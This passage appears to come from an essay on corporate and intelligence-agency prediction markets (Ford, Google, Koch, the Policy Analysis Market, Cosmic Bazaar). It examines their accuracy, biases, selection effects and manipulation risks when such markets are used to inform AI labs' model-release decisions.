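The last row converts the squared errors in the draft, which were about 26% lower for market prices than for in-house forecasts at Ford and 27% lower at Google. Only Ford had a professional forecast to compare with the market. At Google and Koch, the "in-house forecast" came from an expert asked by the organisers to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and the expert may not have put much effort into it.

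The Ford result is based on 78 forecasts, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. The best combination of the two forecasts gave the market about two thirds of the weight and Ford's expert about one third, so the expert knew things that the traders didn't. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that a related betting scheme beat the official forecast 59% of the time in a test at the chip maker Intel.

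### The optimism bias

Traders in Google's prediction market were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Shares that paid out if a project finished on time were overpriced by roughly 25 cents when they traded near 50 cents. Traders showed no clear optimistic bias about demand for Google's products and were slightly too pessimistic about events outside the company.

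Employees assigned to a project, and their friends, leaned towards optimism and didn't profit from it. They may have wanted to impress managers, or they may have believed in their team. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new employees were also too optimistic, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. That suggests mood played a part, since a wish to impress managers wouldn't change with the share price. The paper also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so their opinions weren't independent.

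The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period, as more experienced and successful traders bet against the errors and people who lost tended to stop trading. This took about two and a half years, which is a long time for a lab that wants to know whether its safety tests will be ready in a few months. People using a new internal market should probably lower its estimates of the chance that deadlines will be met.

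Prices in Koch's market showed almost no bias from the beginning. Its organiser invited 58 people with relevant knowledge, and 57 of them took part, making an average of 220 trades each. But Koch asked mostly about events that its employees couldn't influence, such as unemployment and the price of spandex. An AI lab's staff may likewise forecast a rival's release with less bias than their own.

### What managers did with the prices

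Ford's markets on new features had the worst prices in the study. Traders predicted whether a focus group would like an idea, and features with lukewarm support almost never reached the required level of interest, even at prices near 50 cents. After about two weeks, Ford began settling these contracts by the final market price instead of the focus groups' responses, so traders were betting on one another's opinions.

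Ford nonetheless announced in 2011 that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in these markets. If prices were generally too high, a low price was probably a sound reason to drop a feature, but a high price would have been a poor reason to build one.

A senior executive at Google told a company meeting that the firm had failed for six quarters to hire someone to lead a new project, and that employees betting in the internal market had predicted this. Management changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. This is the clearest case of a price prompting action, but the company might have filled it anyway. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure such effects by choosing at random which company goals got a market. They gave up because Google had too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

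Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of the projects became a well-known disaster. They suggest several reasons for these decisions. An executive whose project is failing may not want anyone to be able to measure the failure early. Managers may already know the bad news and not want the whole staff to know it. A forecast of failure can also be inside information, which would require a listed company either to restrict its employees' share trading or to tell investors. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

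Robin Hanson has objected that whether company markets "worked" depends on what the word means, since the companies discontinued them. An AI lab would have the same motives as these companies to close a market on its own safety tests, and a larger share price to protect.

### Two American intelligence markets

The Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design, was to cover eight Middle Eastern countries. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth every quarter, along with American troop activity and casualties. They could also bet on combinations, such as how unstable Saudi Arabia would become if American troops left. An automated market maker with a $50,000 subsidy would trade with them, and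 each bet could be no more than a few tens of dollars.

In an early simulation, a dozen students traded for real money over several days but made only about a dozen trades. The team then ran laboratory tests in which six traders set 255 linked prices in five minutes. An automated market maker gave the most accurate results.

On 28 July 2003, two US senators accused the project of letting people bet on terrorist attacks. The Defense Department cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) reported that traders could have bet on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to Hanson, a colleague had put that example faintly in the background of a sample screen on the website, and the project was really about instability in whole countries. The market provides no evidence about accuracy, but its cancellation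 shows how quickly one badly chosen question can end a public project.

The US intelligence agencies ran its successor on their classified network from 2010 to 2020, with staff trading points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared its prices with 41 reports by expert analysts. They posted 99 forecasts from the reports on the market, most of them reworded so that anyone could check the outcome. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", five other experienced analysts read them and judged what probabilities the words implied.

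The market's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. Traders' newer information doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the market's advantage was largest on questions posted soon after the report and nearly vanished after 50 days. When the readers adjusted their figures for recent news, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

The comparison's weak point is its reliance on readers' interpretations. In 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers judged, their figures differed by 50 points or more. Vague writing is a fault in a report, but some of the measured error came from the readers, whose own opinions influenced how they interpreted the text. Their personal forecasts, made before reading, had an average error of 0.371 and were not significantly worse than the market on a squared-error measure. The study is therefore better evidence against vague language than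 for markets in particular.

The market's prices were also badly calibrated. Of the 15 events priced between 60% and 80%, only four happened. Someone who reviewed every program priced above 60% would have found that most of the alarms were false.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) asked in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* why the agencies made so little use of the market. About 4,300 people had made 190,000 forecasts on it, yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it. No office would take over running it, and its funding ended in 2020.

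In interviews with 25 national security professionals who knew the market or a related project, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts lacking professional reasons to use the market, 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% to people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% blamed difficulty of use, so a better trading screen would probably have changed little.

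A price also comes without reasons, and Stastny and Lehner found a sign that reasons help. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion after reading it. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of those cases, apparently because the report's analysis of causes was better than the forecast drawn from it. A price is probably most useful to an official when it comes with a written analysis.

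### Britain's alternative

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in April 2020, is a forecasting tournament in which civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies state probabilities instead of trading. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that its questions included whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. By 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform. The subjects included artificial intelligence. INFER was starting to run the same questions for its own users. It says that both platforms have influenced policy but gives no example.

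Tournaments have advantages over markets because nobody needs to learn how to trade and organisers can give more weight to people with good records. Samotin and colleagues report that a tournament-style project funded by the US intelligence agencies produced more accurate forecasts than the classified market. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* cautions that the 30% advantage often claimed for the best of these forecasters over intelligence analysts is partly due to a better method of combining forecasts.

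British analysts still express probabilities in words in their official assessments. UK government guidance explains that terms such as "unlikely" stand for approximate ranges of probability, because an exact figure would look more precise than the evidence allows. Officials used to this practice may reasonably distrust the precision of a price of 5.8%.

### Letting prices choose

Hanson's larger proposal is to let prices guide decisions. An organisation picks a measure of success, and traders bet on its value in two conditional markets, one that applies if the organisation adopts a policy and one that applies if it doesn't. If traders expect a better result with the policy, the organisation adopts it. The exchange then returns everyone's money in the market that doesn't apply. Hanson calls the version for governments futarchy.

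The difficulty is that organisations often choose policies for reasons related to the result. For example, a lab might test each new model before deciding whether to release it, while traders can't see the test results.

| Test result | How often it occurs | How often the lab then releases | Chance of an incident if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 90% | 2% |
| Bad | 50% | 10% | 40% |

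Nine out of ten releases follow good tests, so the right price for "incident if released" is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. If a new chief executive saw that price, decided that the tests were an unnecessary delay, and released every model regardless of the results, the chance of an incident would rise to 21%. The 5.8% price would still have been a correct forecast for a lab that takes its tests seriously.

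Selection can even reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose half of all models are risky, with a 40% chance of an incident, and the other half have a 2% chance. An outside audit halves the risk of any model, and labs order one for 90% of the risky models and 10% of the safe ones. The correct price is then 18.1% for "incident if audited" and 5.8% for "incident if not audited". A regulator who chose the policy with the lower price would ban audits, even though they halve the risk.

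### Ways around the selection problem

Hanson replies that the distortion exists only while the people deciding know something the traders don't. One remedy is to publish the test results and let people trade just before the lab decides. The price then moves to 2% or 40%, whichever fits the results. But the lab has to reveal results it may have good reasons to keep secret, and it must not base its decision on anything it holds back. The price also comes too late to help anyone planning ahead, and a short trading session is easier to manipulate.

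Staff who have seen the tests could trade instead, which keeps the results private. But their incentive to trade is weak when the tests went badly, which is when their knowledge matters most. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, an employee who knows about the bad results could expect to make about $502 by moving the price from 5.8% to 40% if the release were certain. Since the lab releases only 10% of models with such results, and the exchange cancels the trade if there is no release, the expected profit is about $50. Some of these employees could also influence the release.

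Another remedy is to randomize some release decisions. If the lab tossed a coin for 5% of them, and the contract counted only when the toss led to release, the correct price would be 21%. But the exchange would cancel the contract 97.5% of the time, so the sponsor would need about 40 times the subsidy to give traders the same expected reward. Worse, the lab would sometimes have to release a model that had failed its tests, which no responsible lab would agree to do. It could safely use coin tosses to withhold a few models that it would otherwise have released. This would show how much release adds to the risk for approved models, but not for rejected ones.

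The easiest fix is to ask a narrower question. One contract could cover "incident if released after good tests" and another "incident if released after bad tests". Both would specify the test and its pass mark. It would then be clear that the first price does not estimate the risk of skipping the tests. But the second contract would apply to only one model in 20, so few people would trade it without a large subsidy. The lab would also have to let an outsider confirm the test result, because otherwise it could report a bad result as a good one.

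### Background, alert or trigger

An organisation can treat a price as one piece of background information, as an alert that starts a review, or as a trigger that automatically stops a release. The more directly the price controls the decision, the more a manipulator can gain by moving it. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) links this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people attach rewards to it.

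Suppose a lab would gain $2 million if a competitor delayed a release by a month. An ordinary contract on whether the release will cause an incident is correctly priced at 5%, and the lab considers pushing the price to 20%. The final column shows how much the sponsor would have to risk losing, under Hanson's rule, for the push to cost the lab as much as it would gain from the delay.

| Use of the price | Chance that the push causes the delay | Value of the push to the rival | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
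|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1% | $20,000 | $640,000 |
| Alert | 10% | $200,000 | $6.4 million |
| Trigger | 100% | $2 million | $64 million |

The chances in the second column are only illustrations. Honest traders who pushed the price back would make the rival pay more, but a sponsor can't rely on them, because well-funded manipulators have misled observers in laboratory markets. With an automatic trigger, manipulators also know exactly how far to push the price, while a human reviewer can ask who has been trading and discount the alert.

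Conditional contracts make a trigger even more vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose the lab cancels the release if the price of "incident if released" is 20% or more at the deadline. With b = 10,000, a rival could raise the price from 5.8% to 20% by buying shares for $1,634. If the lab then cancels the release, the exchange returns the $1,634. The rival risks money only if honest traders push the price back below 20% in time, so it would wait until the last minute to buy.

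Acting on a price can also make it impossible for any price to be right. When it cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, DARPA asked in *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. Suppose a release has a 30% chance of causing an incident, and a regulator who intervenes when the price reaches 20% can cut the chance to 3%. If the price is 20% or higher, the regulator intervenes and the right price is 3%, but if it is lower, the regulator does nothing and the right price is 30%. Traders who expected the regulator to act would have no reason to push the price up to 20%, because they would expect to lose money.

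A better alert contract would let traders bet on whether an outside team, if it reviewed a model, would find a serious fault. The team would review every model whose price passed 20%, along with one in ten of the others, chosen at random. Traders who correctly spotted a dangerous model would be paid even if the review then prevented an incident. A rival who pushed up the price of a sound model would trigger a review that found nothing, and would lose the bet. A lab that pushed its own price down would still face a one-in-ten chance of a review. The choice of which models to review would create little selection bias, because it would depend only on chance and a public price.

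The reviewers would need a written definition of a serious fault and couldn't be allowed to trade. A false alarm would delay the lab by perhaps two weeks, which is far less harmful than wrongly cancelling a release, so the threshold could be fairly low.

### Inside the lab or in public

Employees have information that outsiders lack. At Google, programmers and staff at the main offices made more from trading than other traders did, and they corrected the project teams' optimism. An internal market can also cover unreleased models and test results that no public exchange should list. A public contract on a lab's security failures, for example, could tip off thieves.

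Google's markets covered over 60% of its quarterly goals, but they were open to all employees, so Google had to leave out projects that it wanted only a few people to know about. A lab could invite a small group, as Koch did, but managers could then guess more easily who had bet against a launch. Hewlett-Packard showed traders only one another's ID numbers. A lab would do better to let an outside organisation hold the names, so that managers couldn't demand them.

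Staff don't need to risk much money. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, claims that he ran an experiment more than 20 years ago that disproved the idea that these markets need real money. He makes his living from prediction markets, so he has an interest in this being true, but Koch's unpaid traders and the intelligence agencies' use of points support his claim. But when stakes are small, an employee who wants to please a manager can afford to bet on good news indefinitely.

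A public market is harder for an embarrassed manager to close than an internal one, and outside traders don't fear for their jobs, but they mostly know only what is already public. Outsiders are therefore better placed to forecast when any lab will reach a published benchmark score, and staff to forecast whether their own model will pass a private test. If the lab wants the internal price to reach people who can act on it, its board or regulator should receive it directly, with a record of any market that managers close early.

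None of the company or intelligence trials above tested a market on an AI lab's safety decisions. On the government side, INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has put questions on AI to forecasters alongside Cosmic Bazaar. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has advertised for someone to run a team that maintains a government-wide AI risk matrix and develops its analysis of evidence from all sources. A market price could enter such a matrix as background information without anyone having to promise to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, as estimating that forecasts one percentage point more accurate could be worth tens of billions of dollars in decisions about war. His estimate assumes leaders would decide differently with a better forecast, which the history of the intelligence market gives little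 reason to expect.
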